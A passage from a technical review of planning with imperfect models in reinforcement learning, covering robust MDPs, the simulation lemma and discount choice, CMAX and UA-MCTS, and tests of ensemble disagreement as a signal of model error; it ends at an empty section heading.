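Li, Wan and Hong (2025), in *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, studied the same problem with a fixed budget, which is closer to a planner's situation. Their basic procedure first simulates each alternative once under each model. In each later round, it simulates the current best alternative under every model, and each other alternative only under the model that currently looks worst for it. With ten alternatives and five models, each later round takes 14 simulations instead of 50. The probability of a wrong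 choice falls exponentially as the budget grows.

The procedure can choose correctly without identifying the worst model for an inferior alternative. If sampling noise at first makes the alternative look good under that model, its results under another model may still show that it is worse than the best alternative. Li and colleagues also found that using the same random inputs for all alternatives under one model made choices more accurate, because luck affected the alternatives equally. But reusing inputs across models for one alternative reduced accuracy, because a lucky draw could make an inferior alternative look good under every model.

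These budgets are still far larger than a handful of evaluations. Simulating four plans once under each of four models takes 16 evaluations before the later rounds begin. In their main comparison of sampling rules, Li and colleagues began by simulating every combination of plan and model 20 times.

Fan and colleagues' applications give better evidence for worst-case choice than Frozen Lake does, because their procedures ran enough simulations to keep sampling noise small. In one application, a manager chooses how many servers to employ in a queue after seeing 50 past service times. Several types of distribution may fit these data. The robust method kept every type that passed a statistical test and planned for the worst of them, while the usual method used only the type that fit best.

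When service times varied most, the usual method cost 5.3% more on average. In the 17% of trials where the best fit was the wrong type of distribution, it cost 31% more. When service times varied least, the difference was about 0.1%, and with 500 observations the two methods performed almost identically. The right type of distribution passed the test in every trial, so the experiment does not show what happens when the set leaves it out.

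The second application comes closer to testing that. Fan and colleagues scheduled caesarean sections performed by four obstetricians, using records from a large hospital in China. They gave each method a sample of the recorded durations and tested the resulting schedule on the full records, which no standard distribution fits exactly. The robust method had a lower average cost than all three alternatives, including a common rule that schedules the most predictable operations first.

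### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues call their own framework "overly conservative" and propose looking for less cautious versions. Rectangularity is one source of the excess caution, because it lets the adversary combine errors that could never occur together.

Suppose a porter props open exactly one of two doors each day, and the robot knows only that the probability of it being the east door is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the robot earns 1 for each open door on a route past both, it earns exactly 1 every day. A rectangular adversary chooses each door's probability of being open separately, so it can set both to 0.2, which gives the route a value of 0.4. The robot would then prefer another route that always earns 0.5.

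Caution also compounds over the steps of a plan. If a plan has ten steps that each succeed with an estimated probability of 0.9, it succeeds 35% of the time. Lowering every probability by 0.1 reduces this to 11%. If the errors in the ten estimates are independent, it is very unlikely that all ten are too high by that much.

Tree search can loosen the limits on the adversary further. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) gives every action at every point in the tree its own independent ambiguity set. Two branches that reach the same state can therefore have different worst-case models for it, even though the same true model applies in both.

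Iyengar acknowledges that such an adversary is not always appropriate, especially in problems with no fixed end, but argues that the assumption does little harm if the planner considers only policies that act the same way every time they reach a given state. This addresses the worry that the adversary could change its choice between visits to the same state, but it does not help with the two doors, because they are different states.

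Another reply is to give the adversary a single budget to share across all the actions in a state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops faster methods for these s-rectangular sets. The best policy may then need to choose actions at random. Suppose two actions each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the adversary can lower these probabilities by 0.2 in total. If the planner always takes the first action, the adversary uses the whole budget on it and the value falls to 0.5. If the planner tosses a coin to pick the action, and the adversary has to choose before seeing the result, the value is 0.6.

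The most direct solution would be to keep the real connections between states, such as the single porter behind both doors. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that these connections arise naturally when several probabilities depend on shared parameters. But then the standard robust Bellman equation no longer applies, and a policy that uses only the current state may no longer be optimal. In the example, a robot that found the east door open could infer that the west door is closed.

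Designers can also make the sets smaller. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) uses a Wasserstein radius of ε₀/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, so the radius falls to a tenth of its initial value after 100 visits. Shrinking the radius this way makes sense when the visits happen in the real world, but simulated visits would shrink it just as quickly even if the simulator was wrong.

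*Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) builds the ambiguity set from several models, such as different patterns of customer demand. The set grows and the policy becomes more cautious as the models differ more. This avoids having to choose a radius but, like an ensemble, does not protect against an error that all the models share.

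## How can a planner limit its exposure to model error?

Ensembles and ambiguity sets both depend on an estimate of how wrong the model might be. A planner can also limit the effect of model error without such an estimate. It can plan fewer steps ahead, so that errors have less time to build up. It can also stay close to a policy that already works, or avoid actions whose real outcomes have contradicted the model.

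### How a small error grows

The simulation lemma, a standard result from 2002, bounds the difference between a policy's predicted value and its true value. Suppose every reward is between 0 and 1 and the model predicts rewards correctly, but in each state the absolute differences between its transition probabilities and the true ones add up to at most ε. Because both sets of probabilities sum to 1, the model assigns at most ε/2 of the probability to the wrong next states.

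Let D be the largest difference between predicted and true value in any state.

1. A policy can earn at most 1/(1 − γ), by collecting a reward of 1 at every step. Misplacing ε/2 of the probability at one step therefore changes the value by at most γε/(2(1 − γ)).
2. The predicted and true values of the next state can also differ by up to D, which counts for γD today.
3. Together, D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives

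D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With ε = 0.01, the model misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step. The bound is then 0.45 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, but 49.5 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that errors in predicted rewards matter much less. At γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 at every step adds at most 1 point.

This derivation overstates the worst case. It lets the model misplace another half percent of the total at every step, which adds up to more than 100% after 200 steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track the probability that the model still places correctly. After t steps this is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ, or 37% after 200 steps. Their bound is

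D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)).

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Standard bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

No smaller bound holds in every case. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step until it breaks down, which happens with probability 0.5% at each step, and its model leaves out breakdowns. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100, but the true value is 66.9. A planner's regret can be up to twice the bound, because the model may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one.

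A planner can reduce the standard bound without retraining its model, by lowering γ. The bound is tight only for very small errors, and in the example with γ = 0.99 it is 50% larger than necessary. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers instead that improvements must come from how the model is trained, citing Lobel and Parr as showing that the lemma's dependence on horizon and error is tight.

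### Looking less far ahead

Lowering γ below the task's own discount factor makes the planner give less weight to distant rewards. A reward of 2 that arrives after ten steps is worth 1.81 now at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.70 at 0.9. A planner that used 0.9 would choose an immediate reward of 1 instead.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, express the trade-off as a bound on regret. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

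(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √(log(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)).

Here γ₀ is the task's discount factor and γ is the planner's. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of training samples of each action in each state. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from neglecting distant rewards, and it is zero when γ = γ₀. The second is the loss from model error, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

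Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, barring ties, the only such policy is the one that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In a problem with ten states and two actions, Π rises to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies as γ approaches 1. A longer horizon therefore gives the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one whose value the model overestimates.

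Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random problems of that size, with a task discount factor of 0.99. As they raised the planner's discount factor, its true performance first improved and then got worse. The best discount factor was higher when the model was estimated from more data. But the model's predicted performance kept improving as the discount factor rose, so a planner can't find the best discount factor by comparing predicted values.

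The bound is too loose to set the horizon either. Even with a perfect model, it allows a loss of 90 out of 100 for planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) tightens the bound by accounting for how much actions affect the next state and how much the values of states differ. If changing the action shifts at most 10% of the next-state probability and state values differ by at most 2, the loss from the same reduction in γ is at most 16.5.

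The paper also argues that short horizons suit agents that can't observe everything. An agent that can't tell some states apart has less control over what it will observe next, and may see smaller differences in value. The argument about values holds only if the agent's policy also works well in the underlying states, and the paper acknowledges that this part of the bound is often loose.

Janner and colleagues had already used short horizons in MBPO (2019), which trains a policy on short simulated runs starting from recorded states. But MuZero's results in Go kept improving with deeper search. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues examined this conflict by training MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, robot control, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They limited the depth of the search tree during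 training, then let the policy network act alone.

Search depth made little difference on most tasks. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents trained with a two-step search did reasonably well. Deeper trees helped in those two games, in Ms. Pac-Man and in Acrobot, a swinging-pendulum task, but hurt in a simplified Pac-Man with random mazes. These results concern how to train a policy, and don't show that a two-step search is enough when the policy is poor.

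Searching while acting improved scores less than searching during training. On a scale where full MuZero scores 100%, agents that searched only during training had a median score of 90.3%. Raising trained agents' search budget from its usual level to 625 simulations lowered the median by 4.7 points, possibly because model errors accumulated. But replacing the learned model with an exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so model error was not the main limit on performance in these tasks.

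Later results support shallow search for training. Danihelka and colleagues trained Go agents with two simulations per move, which limited the search to at most two steps ahead. The benefit of planning while acting varies more. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that on three simpler tasks MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training, though its value network may account for some of the gain.

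A shorter horizon also can't correct an error in the first step, and in some problems even one simulated step adds too much error. The hospital robot's map gives a wrong estimate for the whole basement route in a single evaluation, so a shorter horizon would not help.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action, whatever probability the policy network assigns it. Performance fell sharply, even with an exact simulator, probably because the value network was unreliable for actions the policy rarely took. Its training data included few results of those actions.

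*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on its training data and another for how far the evaluated policy departs from the one that collected the data. He et al. measured the effect of this gap between policies in MuZero. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards predicted by each agent's model with the true rewards for the same actions.

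The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over short horizons but less accurate over longer ones. He and colleagues also evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern appeared to strengthen with training, perhaps because the agent's choices became less varied.

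Random action sequences include many that no sensible agent would choose, so the researchers also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later policies. The evaluation errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, even though the later policies were better. A planner that relies on such a model may therefore fail to recognise a better policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the test covered only five steps.

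To test how this affects planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model and ran MCTS with and without guidance from the policy network. Unguided search had some success in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Guided search did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with an exact model. In Breakout, it did not beat the policy network.

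Guidance also kept the search where the model was more accurate. In Cart Pole, simulated runs had smaller value errors in a guided search than in an unguided one. Neglecting improbable moves, as AlphaZero does, therefore has a benefit when the model is learned.

A planner can stay close to a policy by using the exponential update from Gumbel MuZero's training with a small weight, 1/β, on predicted values. Suppose the hospital robot's policy takes the corridor on 99% of trips and the basement on 1%. The map predicts that the basement takes 7 minutes, three fewer than the corridor, but it actually takes 20. With β = 3 minutes, the robot takes the basement on 2.7% of trips and averages 10.3 minutes per trip, compared with 20 if it always followed the map. If the map were right, though, the robot would save only about five seconds per trip out of a possible three minutes, because staying close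 to the policy also limits its use of good new plans.

Gumbel MuZero itself offers less of this protection once an action is among its candidates, because its standard weight on values is large.

A planner can also stay close to its training data without a trusted policy. CEM's first candidates are random action sequences. For a four-legged robot, these are unrelated commands to eight joints, which rarely resemble walking. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to encode short recorded action sequences as "skills", and another to turn skills back into actions suited to the current state. Training pushes the skills towards the bell-shaped distribution that CEM samples from, so random samples decode into realistic movements.

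The model's average error on the planner's first candidates is provably at most its average error on the training skills plus B√(K/2), where B is the largest possible error and K measures how much the distributions of first candidates and training skills differ. If K is 0.02, for example, the extra error is at most a tenth of B. In the experiments, removing the training term that keeps K small also removed the benefit.

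Across three visual world models and four standard tasks, searching over skills raised success from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away. In a maze for the four-legged robot, success rose from 0.4% to 38% on goals two cells away, but reached only 6% on goals four cells away. The bound covers only one prediction step and the first batch of candidates, so CEM can still move towards overrated plans in later rounds.

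### Avoiding actions that have gone wrong

CMAX, a method that Vemula, Oza and colleagues (2020), in *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees*, developed for robots, learns where the model is wrong by acting. It applies to deterministic problems in which the robot must reach a goal at the lowest cost, and each action costs between 0 and 1. The robot repeats four steps:

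1. Plan a short way ahead with the model and carry out the first action.
2. Compare the real next state with the predicted one.
3. If they differ, raise the cost of that action in that state to the total number of states, which is at least the cost of any path that visits each state once.
4. Plan again from the new state, without changing the model's predictions.

Under CMAX, the hospital robot would still go to the basement the first time. When it found the fire door shut, it would mark going through the door as incorrectly modeled and plan a route around it. The robot can start avoiding an action after one failure, but it may need many attempts to learn what the action does.

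When there are too many states to list, CMAX also penalises the same action in all states within a chosen distance of the failure. If this distance is too small, the robot must discover many similar errors one by one. If it is too large, the penalty may block untried actions that would work, including those on the only path to the goal.

CMAX provably reaches the goal if there is always some path that avoids the errors found so far, and if its initial cost estimates are consistent and never too high. The proven upper bound is S² steps for S states, or 100 million steps on a 100×100 grid, but the robots in the experiments needed far fewer.

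In one simulation, a gripper pushed a block around obstacles that were missing from its model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 17 for a planner whose model included the obstacles. Methods that learned to correct the model succeeded in 3 and 10 trials, depending on how they represented the correction. In another test, a real robot used CMAX to carry a dumbbell that the model treated as light. When the robot could not lift the dumbbell over an obstacle, CMAX found a route behind the obstacle that took 36 steps, compared with 26 for a light object.

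Vemula and colleagues also varied how much of the model was wrong. On a 100×100 grid, moving left or right on an icy cell took the robot two cells instead of one, but the model contained no ice. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over 50 runs.

| Icy cells | CMAX | Planner that corrects its model | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 78 | 3,914 |
| 40% | 231 | 219 | 1,220 |
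| 80% | 2,869 | 2,185 | 996 |

Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from real experience without planning, was nearly three times as fast as CMAX when 80% of the cells were icy. This suggests that planning around errors is no longer worthwhile when most of the model is wrong. But Q-learning also got faster as ice was added, perhaps because each slip covered two cells, so the ice changed the task as well as the model's accuracy.

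CMAX can fail if every path to the goal includes an action whose outcome the model predicts incorrectly. *CMAX* (2020), a blog post about the method, gives the example of a spring-loaded door that the robot models as an ordinary door. Every attempt to move the door contradicts the model, so CMAX penalises them all.

*CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020) learns the real cost of actions whose results the model predicts wrongly. After such an action, the robot records the action's cost plus the estimated cost of reaching the goal from where it ended up. The planner can then use the action if the total is low enough. Because these estimates take time to become accurate, an adaptive version follows CMAX's choices at first, then gradually reduces how much extra cost it allows them.

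On a simulated racetrack with icy patches that the model left out, CMAX completed 200 laps in only 2 of 10 trials, because it eventually penalised every way out of a patch. Both new versions completed them in all 10. In a simulated task that required lifting a heavy object 20 times, CMAX succeeded in all five trials at first but in only one by the tenth repetition. CMAX++ always succeeded, and its average fell from 17 steps to 11. Q-learning needed 172 steps the first time but only 10 by the last, in the four trials it completed.

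CMAX++ requires an optimistic model, meaning one that never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal. The hospital robot's map does not meet this requirement in the morning, because it overestimates how long the courtyard route takes. The robot therefore never tries the courtyard and never discovers the mistake.

Uncertainty-adapted MCTS, or UA-MCTS, makes the avoidance gradual. Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2023), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty*, train a small network to predict the squared difference between the model's next state and the real one, using transitions that the agent has experienced. The search uses these predicted errors in all four steps:

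- Selection multiplies an action's exploration bonus by 1 − α, where α is larger for actions with larger predicted errors.
- Expansion usually removes one new action from the tree, most often one with a large predicted error.
- Evaluation gives less weight to simulated runs that pass through unreliable transitions.
- Backing up gives less weight to values from unreliable actions.

For two actions with predicted errors of 0 and 0.2, UA-MCTS in its usual setting multiplies the exploration bonuses by 0.88 and 0.12. The search can still use the second action if nothing else works. In a small maze where the only open route crossed an unmodelled icy cell, UA-MCTS found the way through.

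Kohankhaki and colleagues also changed the rules of three simplified Atari games but left the planner's model unchanged. In Space Invaders, the agent could no longer shoot from five of its ten positions. Ordinary MCTS scored 16.3 out of 24 with the outdated model and 18.4 with a correct one. UA-MCTS scored 23.8 with the outdated model when the researchers gave it the exact error of every transition.

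UA-MCTS could beat planning with a correct model in this game because the positions it avoided as unreliable were also bad positions for reasons unrelated to model error. With learned error estimates, it still beat planning with the correct model in Space Invaders. In Freeway and Breakout it beat planning with the outdated model but not with the correct one, and in Freeway it remained far behind the latter. The paper attributes the shortfall to inaccurate error estimates.

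The theory covers only moderate errors. For a single choice among actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that reducing the exploration bonus gives a better bound on regret than the ordinary rule, if the planner knows how wrong the model is about each action. With a common exploration constant of √2, the proof requires these errors to be at most 0.5. With larger errors, both rules can keep losing reward at a constant rate, however long they run.

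In practice, the planner has to learn the model's errors from experience. For an action unlike any it has tried, the network's error estimate is itself an extrapolation and may be no more reliable than the model's prediction.

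## Can a planner tell when its model is wrong?

UA-MCTS is an example of selective planning, which uses a model only where its predictions seem accurate. Before it acts, a selective planner needs a signal that rises where the model is wrong. The most common signal is ensemble disagreement.

### When every member makes the same mistake

The courtyard takes the hospital robot 8 minutes in the morning and 16 in the afternoon. With enough data, ten copies of its map would all give the average, 12 minutes, so their disagreement would be zero.

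Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) argue in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* that whenever a model is too simple for its task, the networks in an ensemble can settle on the same inadequate approximation, given plenty of data. This is what happened with plan C in the four-member example.

Abbas and colleagues trained ensembles of neural networks on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with x between −1 and 2. Networks with three layers fitted the curve well and disagreed strongly only outside that range. Networks with one layer could not fit the whole curve, and their disagreement did not show where they were wrong. Three related methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty failed in the same way.

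A learned variance did show where the small networks were wrong. Here the network predicts both a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, and training minimises

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

For a given mean, this is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error at that input. The network therefore learns a high variance wherever its predictions are often far off, whether from randomness or a lack of capacity. A map trained this way would give the courtyard 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 4. But it could not learn its error for the basement, where it has no data. Abbas and colleagues therefore suggest combining learned variance with a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

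They also tested how an inadequate model affects planning in Acrobot, using model-based value expansion. This method simulates a few steps onward from a recorded transition, estimates the return at each length, and moves the agent's value estimate towards the average of those returns. Large models sped up learning compared with using no model, but small ones could severely damage it. Giving less weight to simulated steps with a high learned variance let the agent learn efficiently even with a model that otherwise caused failure.

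### The Go-Right task

Talvitie and colleagues designed a task called Go-Right to compare signals that a model is inadequate. An agent starts at the left end of a hallway and must take ten steps right to reach a prize. It loses 1 point for each step right and nothing for a step left. A status light changes between three intensities, and the agent wins only if it arrives just as the light reaches full intensity. Two prize lights then come on, and every further move right earns 3 points. If the agent arrives at the wrong moment, it can step back and try again.

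The task is deterministic, but the status light's next intensity depends on its current and previous intensities, and the model receives only the current one. Given only the current intensity, all three intensities are equally likely to come next, and more data would not change this.

Talvitie and colleagues trained agents with value expansion and ran each method 50 times. Q-learning, which uses no model, learned to win the prize, but agents that relied on the model without checking its accuracy did not.

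One version of the model predicted the average next state. When the agent reached the prize, this model set both prize lights to a third of full brightness, which never happens in the real task. The agent's value table counted anything below half brightness as off, so the model never predicted a win. Limiting the agent to a single simulated step helped only slightly, and the agent still failed to learn a good policy.

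Another version sampled possible next states, drawing each prize light independently. Each light came on with probability 1/3, so both came on together with probability 1/9, although a third of real arrivals win. Agents using this version also failed.

### Comparing measures of uncertainty

The selective agents weighted each simulation length in proportion to exp(−u/τ), where u is its estimated uncertainty and τ sets how strongly uncertainty matters. Talvitie and colleagues compared four ways to calculate u:

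- One-step variance adds up the predicted variances of every state variable and reward along the simulated run. It follows Abbas and colleagues' method.
- Monte Carlo variance simulates 10 or 40 runs and takes the variance of their estimated returns.
- Monte Carlo range takes the difference between the highest and lowest of those returns.
- Bounding-box inference calculates the highest and lowest returns that the model allows, without sampling.

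One-step variance made the agent too cautious because the status light was always hard to predict, even in the middle of the hallway, where it hardly matters. The agent used the model so little that it performed like Q-learning. The Monte Carlo measures count only uncertainty that affects the return, so they allowed the agent to use the model effectively. Of these measures, the range worked better than the variance.

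Talvitie and colleagues then increased the number of prize lights from two to ten and left the rest of the task the same. The model drew each light separately, so its probability of a win fell from 1/9 to (1/3)¹⁰, or 1/59,049. Suppose a win is worth 10 points and any other result is worth nothing. The variance of the modelled return is 100p(1 − p), where p is the modelled chance of winning, so it falls from 9.9 with two lights to 0.0017 with ten. The model's prediction about the prize is much less accurate with ten lights, but the variance measure makes it look almost certain.

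Sampling makes the problem worse. Forty simulated arrivals include at least one win 99% of the time with two lights, but less than 0.1% of the time with ten. With ten lights, both Monte Carlo variance agents did worse than Q-learning. An agent that used the range from 40 runs did better than the variance agents but still worse than Q-learning, because the samples often missed an extreme value.

Bounding-box inference avoids this problem because it ignores probabilities. It starts from a known state, calculates the lowest and highest next value of each variable, and uses those ranges as the input to the next step. Suppose the values of three actions lie in the ranges 2 to 6, 3 to 4, and 0 to 2.5. The agent can be sure of getting at least 3 by choosing the second action, so the method keeps the first two and drops the third, which can't yield more than 2.5.

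A light that might be on or off has a range of 0 to 1, however unlikely it is to be on, so the extra lights made no difference. With two lights, the bounding-box agent did about as well as the Monte Carlo range agents, and it kept its advantage with ten. Besides the ordinary prediction, it needs only one pass through the model with ranges, instead of 40 simulated runs.

### The cost of loose bounds

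Those experiments used hand-written models. With learned regression trees, which predict by sorting cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, the Monte Carlo agents again failed with ten lights, and the bounding-box agent still beat Q-learning.

With neural networks instead of trees, and ten lights, the Monte Carlo agents did well and the bounding-box agent's lead over Q-learning shrank. The networks made a larger error than the trees, because they generally failed to learn that the prize lights could come on at all. Simulated arrivals led either to a familiar state with a high value or to a rare state with a value near zero, and this large spread happened to make the error detectable. The trees mostly predicted impossible states with some of the lights on. These all had values near zero, so the spread was too small to reveal the error.

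The bounding boxes were probably too wide for the neural networks, because the method assumes that all inputs can reach their extremes at the same time. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −1 to 1. Each layer of a network passes its range to the next, so the excess can grow. The agent then uses the model less than it safely could.

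The results on Acrobot were less clear. Talvitie and colleagues used deliberately small models and added a second version of the task with an irrelevant random variable. Planning without checking the model did worse than Q-learning in both versions. Most selective agents matched Q-learning on the ordinary task and learned faster than Q-learning when the random variable was added. One-step variance did best on ordinary Acrobot with regression trees, but Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why.

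There is therefore stronger evidence that selective planning prevents harm than that it improves on learning without a model. The researchers also chose τ for each task by measuring performance in the real environment, which cannot be done in advance for a new kind of model error.

### Disagreement over long simulated runs

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent model used by Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn from images. They trained it five times on each of four simulated control tasks, along with an ensemble of five one-step predictors. From familiar and unfamiliar starting states, they used the model to predict 50 steps, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted positions of the robot's body with the simulated ones.

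The error grew throughout the predicted runs, but disagreement among the ensemble members did not. It stayed low in runs from familiar states, and in runs from unfamiliar states it started high but quickly fell to the same low level. The predictions had drifted towards situations that were common in training, where the members agreed. A robot that had fallen over in the real simulator might still be walking normally in the predicted run.

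The model also overestimated rewards, probably because the common situations in its training data were often successful. The trained policy chose the actions in these tests. A planner that searched for the highest predicted reward might favour runs with overestimated rewards even more.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts a half-cheetah's physical state directly instead of using images. Its predictions from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, which would have warned a planner. This comparison rests on a few example runs, and Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation rather than a firm finding. When the image model received new observations at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, which further supports frequent replanning.

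### A slippery floor

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested whether disagreement rises when the world changes. They trained three predictors for DINO-WM on Push-T and changed the simulation partway through each run. A separate network converted the predicted image features into the block's position so they could measure the error in pixels. The table compares 200 runs for each change with otherwise identical runs without it. All predictions are one step ahead and use recent real images.

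| Change | Error in block position | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 times as large | 0.77 times as large |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Different lighting, same physics | no real change | 1.13 times |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor. Disagreement changed most with the lighting, which did not affect how the block moved.

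To find out why, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion. On the slippery floor, this lowered the error of the original DINO-WM model by 2.5%. It should have made predictions much worse, because the model needed to see that the block was sliding. Replacing the earlier images with ones from another run raised the error of the models tested by 6% to 65%. The models therefore used the content of the earlier images but almost no information about how the block was moving.

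Because all the training data had the same friction, a model could predict well without using the block's motion. Ensemble members that all leave out the same information cannot disagree about it, so Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble would not solve the problem. They propose models that infer friction and similar properties from recent motion.

The difference between the predicted and observed next image did roughly double on the slippery floor. But the planner can compute this difference only after acting. Like CMAX's comparison of predicted and real states, the difference can improve the next plan but not the current one.

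Disagreement was more useful in familiar conditions. One step ahead, its rank correlation with the error in block position was 0.56, where 1 would mean it ranked the errors perfectly. After 15 simulated steps, the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Unlike in Berger and colleagues' experiments, disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, but it became a poor guide to which predictions were worst. The study covers one task, and its three predictors had only about 5% of the original model's training steps. Better-trained predictors might trigger the alarm more or less often. But the original model made equally little use of motion, so more training alone is unlikely to make disagreement respond to the slippery floor.

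### Uncertain does not mean dangerous

Some planners penalise disagreement to avoid accidents, on the assumption that uncertain plans are also dangerous. Wang (2026) tested this assumption in *Learning from World Feedback* with a simulated robot crossing an arena that contained eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner compared 50 plans of ten steps each. The table gives the percentage of 200 episodes that ended in a collision, for different penalties and weights.

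| Weight | Ensemble disagreement | Learned collision risk | Closeness to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement did not reduce collisions and may have increased them. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34%, an increase that would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the episodes for each weight were independent. Wang used the same episodes at every weight, which could make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of this increase.

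The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Disagreement was often high in open areas with little training data, and low near moving obstacles, which the model could predict well once it had data on them. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore choose a predictable route through a narrow gap.

However, the planner's basic cost function counted only the distance to the goal and the effort of moving. Without an added penalty, it did not directly discourage collisions, even those the model predicted perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that disagreement cannot replace a collision penalty, but not how well disagreement detects model error.

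Wang also found that a model's average error is a poor predictor of how well a planner performs with it. In the arena, planning performance with three models was equivalent to within 1 point of reward, although the worst model's squared prediction error was twice the best's. In a pendulum task with hidden damping, one model's squared error was 8.15 times the other's, but average returns were similar, at −187.4 and −189.7. The difference in returns was not statistically significant (p = 0.42), which is weaker evidence of equal performance than the formal equivalence test in the arena.

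Wang's explanation is that hidden factors, such as the damping, mostly cause errors that all candidate plans share, and these shared errors cancel out when the planner ranks the plans.

### One penalty on four tasks

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop Thinking*, measured the effect of a penalty on four simulated tasks, using CEM and a small visual world model. They made four predictions for each plan with one network, randomly switching off parts of it each time, rather than training several networks. The penalty they added to each plan's cost was the variance of the predicted end states multiplied by a weight. TwoRoom is a navigation task, Reacher involves controlling a jointed arm, and Cube involves moving a block with a robot arm. The table gives success rates over 5,000 episodes per setting.

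| Penalty weight | TwoRoom | Push-T | Reacher | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 86.2% | 78.1% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 87.7% | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| 10 | 82.4% | 87.4% | 79.0% | 69.5% |
| 20 | 79.8% | 86.4% | 80.5% | 69.1% |
| 50 | 71.1% | 81.7% | 81.5% | 69.0% |

Every weight hurt performance on TwoRoom, so none helped on all four tasks. If the episodes were independent, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 1.5 to 2 points. The 3.3-point gain on Reacher is therefore convincing, but the best results on Push-T and Cube are borderline, especially since each was the best of four results, one for each weight.

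The disagreement measure did contain some information about which plans were bad. On Push-T, penalizing disagreement with a weight of 3 raised success by 1.4 points, while rewarding it with the same weight lowered success by 16 points. This may be because plans with high disagreement do tend to fail, but the planner already avoids most of them without a penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also removed every training episode that entered one corner of TwoRoom, then gave the planner goals in that corner. It succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 87% when they removed the same amount of data at random. Penalizing uncertain plans raised success by 20 points in one version of this experiment but lowered it by 4 in another. This approach is unreliable when the only way to the goal passes through areas missing from the training data. Updating the model with new observations during the task was more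 dependable, raising success by about 15 points in one version and from 37% to 56% in the other.

Disagreement was also unreliable as a signal to stop searching. On Cube, success fell from 71% after 10 CEM iterations to 61% after 30. One stopping rule achieved 67%, and 69% when it also stopped if disagreement among the best plans rose 15% above its lowest level. Raising that threshold to 30% lowered success to 64%. On Push-T, the rule with the disagreement check stopped too early and reduced success from over 90% to 69%.

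### When disagreement helps

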